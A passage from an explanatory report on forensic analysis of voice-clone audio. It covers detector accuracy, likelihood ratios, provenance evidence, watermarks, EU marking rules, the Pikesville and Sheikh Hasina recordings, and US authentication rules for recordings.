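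Noise, which laboratories encounter constantly, is a further problem. Univaso and San Segundo tested Hive, a commercial detector, on clones of one Argentine man speaking Spanish. When the clones spoke words that were not in the sample, as they would in a forged threat, Hive's average score for "cloned" was 0.86. It also recognised all four of his genuine recordings. But background chatter, or distortion from recording too loudly, could cause Hive to miss a clone. These results are a reason for caution, but the study had only one speaker, and only one clone in the noise test, so it can't establish an error rate.

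The best evidence for detectors comes from Müller and Choong, who ran one alongside the players in their listening game. It stayed above 94.5 per cent accuracy in every condition, across 138 synthesis systems. A good detector can evidently handle a wide range of systems and beat human listeners by a large margin. The result does not establish how accurate it would be on speech from a system outside the test, sent over a bad telephone line.

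### Will detectors ever generalise?

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that these failures are permanent because recording conditions combine in more ways than researchers can collect data for. Recordings differ in device, room, codec, platform, speaking style, language, accent and cloning program. Ten devices, ten rooms, ten codecs and ten cloning programs make 10,000 combinations, and an eleventh program adds another 1,000. Researchers collect data a little at a time, so the shortfall, which the paper calls "coverage debt", keeps growing.

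The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if a detector needs examples of nearly every combination. Engineers can simulate many of them, as King describes, by adding telephone effects, compression and noise to recordings they already have. A forensic laboratory also has an easier task than a bank or a social network, which must handle any recording it receives. The laboratory needs to cover only the case at hand, such as a 12-second threat in English on a known voicemail system, where only the cloning program is unknown.

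Berisha and colleagues do not think that experience with some combinations will carry over to the rest. Speech recognition works in new places because a sound such as "ee" stays recognisable in a car or a kitchen, but a detector depends on the flaws that a particular program leaves, and the next program may leave different ones. To support this, they re-analysed tests of three detectors on more than 160 sets of fakes released between 2019 and 2024, each paired with nine collections of genuine speech. Errors were fairly low for the fakes up to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024. They were highest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media, and lowest when it came from people reading aloud.

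This is the strongest part of the argument, but the rise may show only that detectors go out of date, not that they can't be updated, because the 2024 programs were newer than the material the detectors were trained on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* proposes constant updating. An update that comes a month after a fraud is too late to help a bank, but a court usually hears a case long after the recording appeared. By then, a laboratory can obtain the cloning programs of that date, except any that their makers never released, and retrain or test its detector on them.

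Another premise is that forgers can choose the conditions in which detectors do worst, so security depends on the worst case and not the average. King's account suggests that this applies to some forgers more than others. A person who uses a popular cloning service without modification leaves traces of a known program, which a detector can readily learn. To evade detection, a forger needs a new method of synthesis or further processing to hide the traces. This may not take much skill, since some detectors failed after almost trivial changes to a program they had trained on, which a typical computer science undergraduate could make. Still, an average result is more informative when the alleged forger is an amateur with a subscription to a cloning service than when the forger is a skilled opponent.

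Finally, Berisha and colleagues argue that cloned and real speech increasingly overlap, especially after a telephone line has degraded both, and that no amount of training data can separate recordings that do not differ. Some errors are therefore probably unavoidable, but Berisha and colleagues do not establish how many, and courts often accept imperfect evidence. In Müller and Choong's test, the unavoidable error rate cannot have been more than about 5 per cent, because a detector classified the rest of the recordings correctly.

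Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to flag suspicious recordings for further checks, and not basing any important decision on a score alone. That is good advice for a score straight from a website, but it leaves open whether a laboratory that tests a detector for a specific case can do better.

### What a flag is worth

The rates at which a detector flags clones and genuine speech give a likelihood ratio (LR). Take a detector that catches 90 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings:

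LR for a flag = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

A detector that flags 90 per cent of clones and 5 per cent of genuine recordings is 18 times as likely to flag a clone as a genuine recording. If 1 per cent of 10,000 voicemails are clones, it would flag 90 of the 100 clones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine messages. Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages would be clones, so the probability that a flagged message is a clone is about 15 per cent. Concluding from "90 per cent accurate" that a flagged voicemail is 90 per cent certain to be fake is the prosecutor's fallacy, although here the error would probably help the defence.

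The absence of a flag is evidence too:

LR for no flag = 0.10 / 0.95 = about 1/9.5

Of the 9,415 messages the detector does not flag, ten are clones, or about 0.1 per cent. The next table adds a weaker detector, which catches half the clones and wrongly flags 30 per cent of genuine recordings, as might happen with an unfamiliar cloning program and a poor line. The last column covers the case where the other evidence makes a clone and a human speaker equally likely before the detector's result is considered.

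| Detector | Result | LR for a clone | Probability of a clone if 1% are clones | Probability of a clone if the odds start even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | Flagged | 18 | 15% | 95% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | Not flagged | 1/9.5 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 30% | Flagged | 1.7 | 1.7% | 63% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 30% | Not flagged | 1/1.4 | 0.7% | 42% |

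Neither result from the weaker detector should change a juror's view much. If a prosecutor told the jury that "the software found no sign of cloning", a juror who had put the chance of cloning at 50 per cent should lower it only to 42 per cent.

One per cent may be too high a starting point for voicemails in general, but it is surely too low when the suspect disputes the voicemail and has evidence that a rival threatened him. The jurors must choose the starting point, as with the prior weights for cloning.

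Of the two rates behind the LR, the rate of wrong flags is easier to measure, because a laboratory can record real people over the same voicemail system. The share of clones that the detector catches depends on the program that made them, which may be impossible to identify. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings, as before, but catches only half the clones from the forger's program, the LR for a flag falls from 18 to 10, which is still useful. The LR for no flag goes from 1/9.5 to 1/1.9, losing most of its value. If the detector catches only a fifth of the clones, a flag still has an LR of 4, but the lack of a flag has almost no value as evidence. A flag from a detector with a low, well-measured rate of wrong flags therefore deserves more trust than a clean result from the same detector.

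### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A flag discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Calibration uses the score itself. The method is the same as for voice comparison, except that the laboratory compares scores from genuine and cloned recordings instead of scores from same-speaker and different-speaker pairs.

Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, use a simple version of the method. If the scores of each group form a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, then

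natural logarithm of LR = a × score + b

a = (average clone score − average genuine score) / σ²

b = −a × (average clone score + average genuine score) / 2

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the curves' width. Suppose, with invented figures, that on clean recordings clones average 0.8, genuine speech averages 0.2 and σ is 0.2. Then a is 15 and b is −7.5. The lawyer's score of 0.87 gives 15 × 0.87 − 7.5 = 5.55, which corresponds to an LR of about 260 in favour of a clone.

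But the voicemail came over a mobile network. Suppose that network raises the average score for genuine speech to 0.6 and changes nothing else. Now a is 5, b is −3.5, and the same score of 0.87 gives an LR of about 2.3. "87 per cent AI-generated" would be strong evidence in the first setting and nearly useless in the second, and the lawyer's printout would not show which setting applied.

Negroni and colleagues found that the reliability of their synthetic-speech detectors depended heavily on the calibration data. They built five small detectors, each for one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as jumps in pitch or an over-smoothed spectrum, so that an expert could tell a court which flaw the software had found. They then calibrated the detectors with four kinds of material and tested them on the 2019 ASVspoof fakes. Only a pooled set of fakes from the same 2019 challenge brought the log-likelihood-ratio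 cost (Cllr) below 1. With simulated fakes, or fakes from 2015, the output was less useful than reporting a likelihood ratio of 1 every time. The amount of material hardly mattered, and 50 examples of each type of fake were enough.

The best Cllr was 0.638, with an EER of about 20 per cent, far worse than the best detectors achieve. Negroni and colleagues present the work as exploratory. They add the five results together, which is valid only if the flaws occur independently. If one fault in a program triggers two detectors, the total counts it twice. Some genuine recordings from everyday settings also showed the supposed flaws of synthesis, so a flag can be wrong even if the flaw behind it can be explained to a jury.

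### Detectors built around one person

The methods described so far look for general signs of synthetic speech. Person-of-interest methods instead test whether the questioned recording fits the way the allegedly cloned person talks. They build a profile from genuine recordings of that person and reject a questioned recording that falls too far outside it. A forensic laboratory usually has genuine recordings already, because it needs them for the voice comparison.

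Cuccovillo and colleagues explain that the profile does not depend on a list of cloning programs, so a new program should cause less trouble. But the method does depend on the reference recordings, and it may reject the real person if they are old or come from a different microphone. Early versions compared speaker embeddings on the assumption that clones cannot match them closely, but good clones often do. Newer versions compare formants or individual speech sounds.

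A recording could fail to fit the profile because it is synthetic, because another man spoke, or because the suspect had a cold. This ambiguity is less of a weakness in the shopkeeper's case than it seems, because the court mainly wants to know whether the suspect said the words, and he did not if the voice is a clone or another man's.

*Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* tested which measurements distinguish a person's real voice from clones of it. The researchers used recordings of six American speakers, four from YouTube interviews and two from clean public collections, and made more than 250 fake sentences for each speaker with two commercial programs. They built one statistical model of each speaker's real speech and one of the fake speech, then used the two models to calculate likelihood ratios. The table gives the range of results.

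| Measurement | Cllr, interview speakers | Cllr, clean recordings | EER, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formants in the middle of the vowel in "foot" | 0.21–0.31 | 0.42–0.44 | 4–15% |
| Formants over the whole recording | 0.66–0.87 | 0.81–0.94 | 21–38% |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | 0.76–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 | 28–37% |
| Pitch over the whole recording | 0.86–0.91 | 0.96–0.97 | 31–42% |

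The clones reproduced the overall character of each voice much better than they reproduced one particular vowel. An expert can also explain vowel evidence to a jury, because a vowel's formants depend on the position of the tongue, whereas nobody can identify which features a neural network has used.

The method is less ready for use in court than its results suggest. As a control, the researchers used the "foot" vowel to try to separate two genuine sessions by the same speaker, and the EER was 17 to 28 per cent. The method therefore partly detects a change of recording session, which may also explain some of its success with clones. It was also trained on fakes from the programs it was tested against, and a laboratory may not have such samples. The vowel is also uncommon, so a 12-second voicemail might contain it once, in "good" or "could", or not at all.

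Automatic comparison systems have traditionally used the MFCCs in the table to describe a voice, so it is unsurprising that a clone matches them. Univaso and San Segundo found that MFCCs can still seem to be an excellent test for cloning. They trained a classifier on average MFCCs from 10,798 recordings, half of them cloned. On 1,000 more recordings from the same collection, its precision was 0.98, meaning that 98 per cent of the recordings it called cloned were cloned. On 24 recordings from another collection, half of them cloned, its precision was 0.50, no better than guessing. Most of the genuine recordings in the second collection resembled the clones in the first. The researchers conclude that the method works only when the examiner knows the cloning program and has trained the classifier on its output.

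London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York are trying to develop a method that forensic laboratories could use to detect deepfake audio. Bartle, Boyle and colleagues say in *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* that experts in the UK have no established and validated framework for questions about deepfakes. Phoneticians on the project compare real and cloned speech for differences in vowels, consonants, voice quality, hesitations and breathing, while signal-processing specialists look for regularities that a listener would not notice. The police are also testing automatic detectors. The researchers plan to combine all three approaches and then test them on recordings they have not used before.

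It will be important to test detection features across accents, because a feature that exposes a clone of a Yorkshire speaker may not work for someone with a different accent. Wormald and colleagues have therefore recorded four speakers each of southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong English, and plan to convert each of the 16 voices into every other. Neither project has yet published error rates for a complete method.

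### A rule for casework

Malinka and colleagues, whose Czech examiner gave two clones the kind of LR that genuine recordings get, propose a procedure for laboratories:

1. Check whether anyone has validated the detector for recordings like the questioned one, in language, channel, codec, length, noise and, as far as possible, type of synthesis.
2. If so, confirm its performance in those conditions and calibrate any score that will go into the report.
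3. If not, make genuine and cloned recordings that imitate the case, and validate and calibrate the detector on those.
4. If neither is possible, report the origin of the recording as inconclusive.

A laboratory that retrains the detector must test it on recordings it did not use for the retraining. If the defence says that somebody changed a few words, the laboratory must also test the detector on short stretches of speech, because a result for the whole message may miss the altered words.

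In the shopkeeper's case, the laboratory could reuse the recordings of 60 local men and their voice clones from its voice comparison test. It would play the recordings through the same kind of phone and voicemail system, cut each to 12 seconds, and run the detector. This would give a reliable estimate of how often the detector wrongly flags real speech as cloned. The detection rate for clones would apply only to the cloning programs tested, which the report should name.

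A forensic report would state its conclusion about whether the speech is synthetic separately from its conclusion about who the speaker is. A bank can combine the two tests, and engineers build systems that do so, because the bank only has to accept or reject a caller. In court, the two questions depend on different evidence. For example, a rival's subscription to a cloning service is relevant to whether a machine made the message, but is not relevant to whether the suspect's brother left it.

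Jurors can still combine the two conclusions. In the earlier example with three explanations, the voice comparison left a 57 per cent probability that the suspect spoke, 17 per cent for another man and 26 per cent for a clone. If the better of the two detectors above then flags the message, the probability of a clone rises to 86 per cent and the suspect's falls to 11. If it does not, the probability of a clone falls to 4 per cent and the suspect's rises to 74. This calculation assumes that clones good enough to pass the voice comparison are no harder to detect than others. That is doubtful, so the probability of a clone when the detector does not flag the message is probably higher than 4 per cent.

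Nobody has tested the procedure, as Malinka and colleagues acknowledge. Its main drawback is that many cases will end at step 4, at least until laboratories have suitable recordings and current cloning programs. That could hurt an innocent suspect whose lawyer cannot use a score of "87 per cent AI-generated", but it also prevents prosecutors from using a score of "3 per cent" against him. The police can still treat an unvalidated score as a lead, roughly as Berisha and colleagues recommend, and ask the phone company for its records.

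When the result is inconclusive, a report would do better to say that the laboratory had no validated way to determine whether a person or a machine produced the speech, and that the LR for the speaker rests on the assumption that a person did. Writing that "the examiner found no evidence that the recording is synthetic" suggests that the recording passed a test.

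## Proving where a recording came from

If the laboratory cannot tell whether a machine made the voicemail, the police can still ask the phone company which number called the shop and when. The answer is part of the recording's provenance, its documented history from the device that made it to the court. A detector analyzes only the sound, but provenance evidence such as a call log shows what people and devices did with the recording, so it can help even when the clone is perfect.

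### From the phone to the courtroom

Copies of the shopkeeper's message may exist on the phone company's server, on his phone and in an email he sent to the police. The server's copy is usually the best one to examine, because saving or sending a message can convert it to another format and destroy traces that an examiner needs.

Whoever collects the file should immediately calculate its hash, a short string of characters computed from every bit of the file. Changing one bit produces a completely different string. If the hash at trial is the same as the hash at collection, nobody altered the file in between. The hash can't detect earlier changes, so if somebody swapped the message for a fake before the police arrived, the two hashes would still match.

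Call records cover some of that earlier period. The phone company's log should show a call to the shop at the right time, a little longer than the 12-second message. Without one, the shopkeeper's account is doubtful. A matching call would show that one phone line called another, but not who held the phone or what anyone said. A caller can also make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, so the police need the company's own records of how the call reached the shop. Those records also matter to the suspect, because his phone shows no call to the shop, but he could have deleted the entry. He could not have deleted it from the company's log.

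If the jury believes her, a witness who watched the suspect leave a threatening voicemail could establish who spoke, which no audio file can do. Voicemails seldom have such a witness. If a rival faked the threat with a voice clone, the nearest equivalent would be the cloning service's logs, which might show that the rival's account uploaded the suspect's voice and generated the message. If the rival ran a downloaded program on his own laptop, no company would have such logs, but the laptop might hold the files.

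### Inside the file

A sound file's metadata may include the device model, the software version, the time and the type of compression. An examiner can compare these details with test recordings from the same model of phone. If a file supposedly came straight from a phone but contains the name of an editing program, that needs an explanation. It may be an innocent one, since people trim recordings and messaging apps rewrite them. Because dates depend on the device's clock and free tools can change almost any of this information, metadata is better for detecting careless forgeries than for proving that a recording is authentic.

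The sound can also reveal edits. *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (2026), a Chinese television report by CCTV News, shows the forensic examiner Geng Puyang demonstrating two ways to find them. Every recorder adds some noise, even in a silent room. In one demonstration, the noise at 6,000 to 7,000 hertz changed halfway through a recording because the second half came from another device. In the other, a short phrase occurred twice with identical spectrograms. Nobody says a phrase exactly the same way twice, so somebody must have copied and pasted it.

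Neither technique would help much with the shopkeeper's voicemail. The phone line would have removed noise as high-pitched as the noise that revealed the first splice. A cloning program can also generate a word anew each time, so a forger doesn't need to paste the same one twice. Geng's colleague Zeng Jinhua told CCTV News that sending a file over a network can erase many traces of forgery, and that proving a recording fake is easier than proving it real. Zeng said that even after trying every professional tool on the market, an examiner can report only that they found no sign of synthesis or editing.

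### The hum of the mains

Recorders near electrical equipment often pick up a faint hum from the mains. Its frequency, the electric network frequency (ENF), is nominally 50 hertz in most countries and 60 in North America. It drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same across a whole grid.

To use the mains hum, an examiner isolates a narrow band around 50 or 60 hertz, measures its frequency from moment to moment, and looks for the same pattern in a log kept by a grid operator or laboratory. A good match shows when somebody made the recording and on which grid. A break in the pattern can also reveal a cut, even without a log.

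Matching the hum to the log works best on long recordings, because a few seconds of drift will resemble many other moments in the log. A battery-powered phone far from any wiring may pick up no hum at all. The voicemail is a poor candidate because it is short and because the phone line removes sound as low as the hum, leaving at best some of its higher multiples. A skilled forger can filter out one hum and add another. If somebody plays an old recording aloud near mains equipment and records it again, the new file will contain the hum from the day of the playback.

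### A genuine recording of a synthetic voice

Suppose the rival generates the threat on a laptop, calls the shop from a real phone, and holds the phone to the laptop's loudspeaker. The result is a genuine voicemail of synthetic speech. The shopkeeper truthfully testifies that he found it on his phone. The company's log contains the call, the hashes match, and an examiner finds one device, one continuous background and no cuts. All this evidence is correct, but it establishes only that the file faithfully records the sound that reached the microphone, not that a person spoke the words.

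Playing the clone aloud may also make it harder to detect, because the loudspeaker, the room and the phone line each remove or blur some traces of synthesis. They add traces of their own, such as a second layer of echo, but a genuine speakerphone call can sound much the same. The call record is more helpful because it still shows which phone made the call. It would lead the police to the rival if he used his own phone, but if he borrowed the suspect's, they would need evidence of who had it at the time.

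### Recordings signed at capture

Instead of reconstructing a recording's history afterwards, a device can document it from the start. The best-known standard for this, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. With a recording app that supports it, the process would work like this:

1. The app records the sound and calculates a hash of it.
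2. It writes a statement, called a manifest, that contains the hash and details such as the app, the device and the time.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the company responsible for the app or device.
4. If somebody later trims the recording in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that describes the edit and refers to the earlier one.
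5. Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash, check the signatures and confirm that the certificates are valid.

A valid credential is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and it identifies whose key signed it. The signed information can still be false. An app with a wrong clock will sign the wrong time, and an app that records a voice clone from a loudspeaker will sign a valid credential for that recording. The keys and devices can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked certificates for its camera credentials after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it had not captured.

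The credential is also easy to lose. Converting the file, uploading it to a platform that discards metadata, or re-recording it from a loudspeaker removes the credential, and ordinary voicemail systems don't carry it at all. Most genuine recordings have no credentials, so a missing one is no reason for suspicion. The standard is most useful to people who expect a dispute, such as a police force that records interviews and could sign them so that at least the origin of the known recording is beyond dispute.

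### Watermarks in the sound

A watermark is a faint signal that a cloning program adds to its output and that software can detect later. Because the signal is in the sound and not in the file's metadata, it can survive conversion to another format. Meta's AudioSeal uses two neural networks trained together, one to add the signal and one to detect it. The second network scores each tiny slice of sound separately, so it can indicate which words in a partly synthetic recording carry the mark. AudioSeal can also embed a 16-bit code, enough to distinguish about 65,000 customers or versions of a program. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a similar signal to audio from Google's generators.

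Audio watermarks withstand mild processing well but deliberate attacks much less well. Researchers who tested the leading watermarks in 2025 found that none survived every kind of distortion. Neural codecs were especially damaging because they rebuild the sound from a compact code and tend to leave out anything a listener would not miss, including a good watermark.

Finding a watermark is therefore far more informative than not finding one. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all clones come from programs that add a mark, and that the mark survives a phone call 60 per cent of the time. The software would then find it in 30 per cent of clones. If it also wrongly finds a mark in one genuine recording in 10,000, the likelihood ratios (LRs) are

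LR for a mark = 0.30 / 0.0001 = 3,000

LR for no mark = 0.70 / 0.9999 = about 0.7

If a clone and a human speaker seemed equally likely beforehand, a mark raises the probability of a clone to above 99.9 per cent, while the absence of a mark lowers it only to about 41 per cent.

The figure of 3,000 holds only if nobody planted the mark. Meta has published AudioSeal's code, so anyone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can use it to add a mark. The mark would then show only that the recording went through AudioSeal, not that a machine made the speech. A mark from a company that keeps its tool private is harder to plant, but an independent laboratory would need the company's cooperation to measure how often the check is wrong.

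### The European duty to mark synthetic speech

The share of clones with a mark should now rise, at least in Europe. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems have had to comply since 2 December 2026, the deadline set by a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

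The dates will matter in court for years. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that nobody has to mark content that was already circulating before 2 August. A rival who cloned the suspect's voice in October 2026 with an older program could also have received an unmarked file from a provider that was obeying the law. The Act also has permanent exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime.

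In June, the EU published a voluntary code describing how providers can comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), providers will usually need at least two methods, because no single one is reliable enough. For audio, these are signed and time-stamped metadata and an inaudible watermark. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that providers can rely on the code to show that they comply.

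A public website that runs an open cloning model must mark what it produces. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the duty applies to AI systems rather than to the models inside them, so it also binds a company that builds a cloning website on somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, the duty covers free services too, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to those that fall under Article 50.

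But a person who downloads the same model can run it at home. If a separate step adds the watermark after the speech is generated, removing it may only require deleting a line of code. A marking rule will hardly deter a rival who is prepared to frame somebody for making threats. Even if nine clones in ten carried a mark, the absence of one in the invented example would lower the probability of a clone only from 50 to about 32 per cent. The duty will probably mainly expose amateurs who use commercial services and do not think to remove the mark.

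### The school principal in Maryland

Two disputes show how the different kinds of evidence can be used together. In January 2024, people in Pikesville, near Baltimore, shared a recording in which the high school's principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish residents. He denied saying it and received threats. In April, Baltimore County Police's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) reported "conclusive evidence" that the recording was not authentic, and attributed it to AI. The police had arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whom Eiswert had been investigating over a payment of nearly $2,000.

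The audio analysts were less unanimous than the announcement implied. Lake, in *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*, reports that one analyst found traces of AI-generated content, with background noise that a person had added later for realism. Another thought somebody had spliced several recordings together with unknown software. Hany Farid, who helped analyse the recording and later co-wrote the listening study by Barrington and colleagues, was more cautious. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) reports that the analysts concluded the recording was suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. Experts consulted by a local newspaper ran several detectors, which consistently classified it as fake, but Griffin and Fenton (2024), in *Ex-athletic director framed principal with AI-generated voice, police say*, add that the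 experts could not be completely sure.

The most detailed analysis came out at a hearing in January 2025, which the lawyer Michael Berman describes in *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*. According to Berman, Catalin Grigoras, a forensic audio specialist at the University of Colorado, reported "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools" but testified that the added background noise could have covered them. He did find six major discontinuities, a word cut short, and background noise that changed across a break. The recording also had 44 seconds of speech without a breath, although an adult normally breathes every few seconds.

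Grigoras concluded that the file was inconsistent with an original recording. Either a person had edited speech made by an AI tool, or a person had made the speech entirely by editing. Editing alone would have taken a vast amount of Eiswert's real speech and a lot of time, which favours the AI explanation but doesn't prove it. The judge admitted the report and let the jury decide between the two explanations, remarking that it did not really matter which was right.

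It would matter to a voice examiner, because a rant assembled from pieces of Eiswert's real speech could produce a high same-speaker LR, much as a partial spoof can. Grigoras also never had the original file, though he had recommended obtaining it. Berman reports that Grigoras worked from one or two links to a website, and compression on the site could have removed some of the evidence.

Account records linked the recording to Darien, though nothing in its sound did. Someone had emailed it from an anonymous Gmail address to three teachers, including Darien. Google's records gave the internet address used to create the account, and FOP Lodge 4's *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal* reports that this address was registered to Darien's grandmother. The account's recovery phone number was registered to Darien. One of the teachers told police that Darien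 and a colleague had phoned to tell her to check her email.

Police also found that he had used the school's network to search for OpenAI tools, according to CBS News' *School principal was framed using AI-generated racist rant, police say*. OpenAI did not then offer the public a way to copy a particular person's voice, so the searches are better evidence of his interest in AI than of which tool made the recording.

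The account records are good evidence of who sent the recording, but they could not clear Eiswert alone, because someone with a grudge could also have leaked a real recording from an anonymous account. The audio analysis showed that the file was not an original recording of him, but it could not identify who made it. Darien told detectives that he had nothing to do with it. He later accepted a plea deal and four months in jail for disrupting school operations. According to Newsday, it was an Alford plea, in which a defendant acknowledges the evidence without directly admitting guilt, so no jury decided who made the recording or how.

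### The leaked call of Sheikh Hasina

In Bangladesh, by contrast, prosecutors defended a recording that the accused's side called fake. Sheikh Hasina was prime minister during the protests of July and August 2024, in which up to 1,400 people died, according to UN investigators. In a phone call dated 18 July 2024, a woman says she has ordered the security forces to use lethal weapons and shoot protesters wherever they find them. The man on the line was said to be Hasina's nephew, Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, then mayor of Dhaka South. A special tribunal convicted Hasina in her absence in November 2025 and sentenced her to death. Besides the recordings, the case included 54 prosecution witnesses. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025) raised concerns about the fairness of the trial.

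Several organisations examined the call in different ways. The BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* reports that audio specialists from the group Earshot tested the version that appeared online in March 2025. The Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, analysed a copy for The Daily Star's *'Shoot directly'*. Al Jazeera's *'Shoot them'* (2025) describes separate checks for AI manipulation and for the callers' identities. The Daily Star's *July uprising* reports that a police laboratory officer testified in a related trial that both voices matched.

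| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of editing, steady background noise, mains hum throughout | Authenticity: nobody cut this recording | What happened before somebody made this recording |
| Natural rhythm, intonation and breathing, no synthetic artefacts | Authenticity: people spoke | A clone good enough to pass |
| Voices match known recordings of Hasina and Taposh | Identity: the voices sound like theirs | Clones of both |
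| Phone numbers belong to the two callers, and documents show a call on 18 July | Identity, and that a call took place | What the callers said |
| Investigators took recordings from the state monitoring centre | Authenticity: a history that does not start with the leak | What happened before the seizure |

The mains hum is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Earshot thought that somebody had probably recorded the call in a room while it played on a speaker. The hum may well come from that room. If so, an unbroken hum is good evidence that nobody edited the room recording, but the hum would also be unbroken if the speaker had been playing a clone. The BBC also does not mention a match with a grid log, which could have dated the room recording. Earshot's judgement that the speech was very unlikely to be synthetic does address the possibility of a clone, but its reliability depends on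 how well such analysis works on a phone call replayed through a speaker.

The phone records are useful because they do not depend on anyone's voice. The Daily Star obtained documents showing that the receiving number was registered with the Prime Minister's Office and that Hasina had used it since at least 2019. Taposh's number was in official directories. A forger would therefore have needed to know about a real call between the two, which rules out most pranksters but not someone with access to the state's surveillance records.

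For this reason, the best evidence that the recording was not forged would be the file's history at the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre, the government body that recorded the calls. The Daily Star's *‘Rab helicopters will strike from above’* (2025) reports that an investigator, Tanvir Hassan Zoha, testified that he recovered 69 audio clips and three call data records there in December 2024. That was more than two months before the leak, so the prosecution did not have to rely on a file from the internet. If the centre's logs showed that its system stored this recording on 18 July, a forger would have had to alter the logs as well.

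This history has weak points. Zoha was also one of the prosecutors, and by the time he collected the clips, Hasina's opponents had replaced the government that ran the centre. Some of the wider collection had a less certain source. In January 2025 the tribunal ordered checks on recordings that prosecutors had obtained "from various sources and online platforms", The Daily Observer (2025) reported. An outside examiner with access to the centre's original storage could have resolved many of these doubts. In a separate case, the tribunal rejected a request from two former officials to have foreign experts examine a call recording, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*.

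The judges gave little weight to the recording's history. According to the summary of the verdict in Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*, the police laboratory found the conversations genuine and not AI-generated, and the judges agreed after listening to them in court. Their listening adds almost nothing, because people accept most good clones as real. The stronger evidence that the recording was genuine was the call records, the seizure at the monitoring centre, and two independent examinations that found no sign of editing. Together these make a forgery hard to explain, but they don't rule it out.

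In *Accountability as Instrument*, a highly critical account of the trial, Khan (2026) objects that the tribunal admitted the recordings without a separate hearing on how the state had obtained them. Khan is concerned that the interception may have been unlawful, which would not make the call any less genuine. But the hearing would also have required someone to explain, under questioning, who recorded the call, where the file was stored and who had handled it since.

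## Disputed recordings in court: fabricated evidence and false claims of fakery

Most recordings reach a jury without expert testimony. One side plays the recording, a witness says where it came from or whose voice is on it, and the other side may object. If the objection is that the recording is a deepfake, the judge has to decide whether the jury should hear it, usually without a validated detector and often without the file's full history.

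### What Rule 901 requires

Under Rule 901, authenticating a recording in American federal courts requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is genuine. A recording meets this low standard if a reasonable juror could find that it is probably genuine, even if the judge does not believe it is.

The evidence needed depends on what the recording is offered to prove. If the prosecutor offers the voicemail only to explain why the shopkeeper changed his locks, the shopkeeper's testimony that he found it on his phone is enough. To offer it as the suspect's threat, the prosecutor also needs evidence that the suspect left it.

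Rule 901(b)(5) lists an opinion identifying a voice as one example of evidence that satisfies the requirement. Anyone can give that opinion if they have heard the person speak, whether in person, by telephone or on a recording, in circumstances that connected the voice with that person. The witness needs no training, and courts have accepted slight familiarity. A detective who first heard the suspect in the police interview could identify him on the voicemail.

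### Whether recognising a voice is still enough

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a settlement dispute in a federal court in Virginia, the plaintiff said the defendant was speaking on a recorded phone call, and the defendant called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a person who knew the defendant's voice had identified it as his or hers. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, discusses the case in a memo published by the committee (2026). He accepts that such testimony may meet the present standard, but thinks the standard is too low because deepfakes can fool people who know the voice.

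Ed Cheng, another law professor, sees no need for a new rule. In an essay that Capra quotes, he argues that people trusted recordings because they were hard to forge. If forging them becomes easy, jurors will trust them less and will look instead at the witness who presents them. Eyewitnesses are also less reliable than most people think, and courts generally handle that with cross-examination, experts and the occasional warning to the jury. Rule 901(b)(5) could be defended in much the same way. The business partner who recognises the suspect's voice still helps to rule out other men, and most people who offer a voicemail in court have not forged it. If every recording needed more than a witness who recognises the voice, a tenant with an abusive message from her landlord might have to hire an expert.

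The comparison with eyewitnesses is imperfect because a voice clone is made to resemble its target, whereas a bystander resembles the robber by chance. Rule 901(b)(5) keeps out forgeries only if people who know the voice usually reject them, and Barrington and colleagues' listeners accepted most clones of strangers' voices. The partner can be honest and right about how the message sounds and still authenticate a fake, so cross-examination will find no lie to expose. Capra adds that even if jurors eventually learn to distrust recordings, deepfakes will fool many of them in the meantime.

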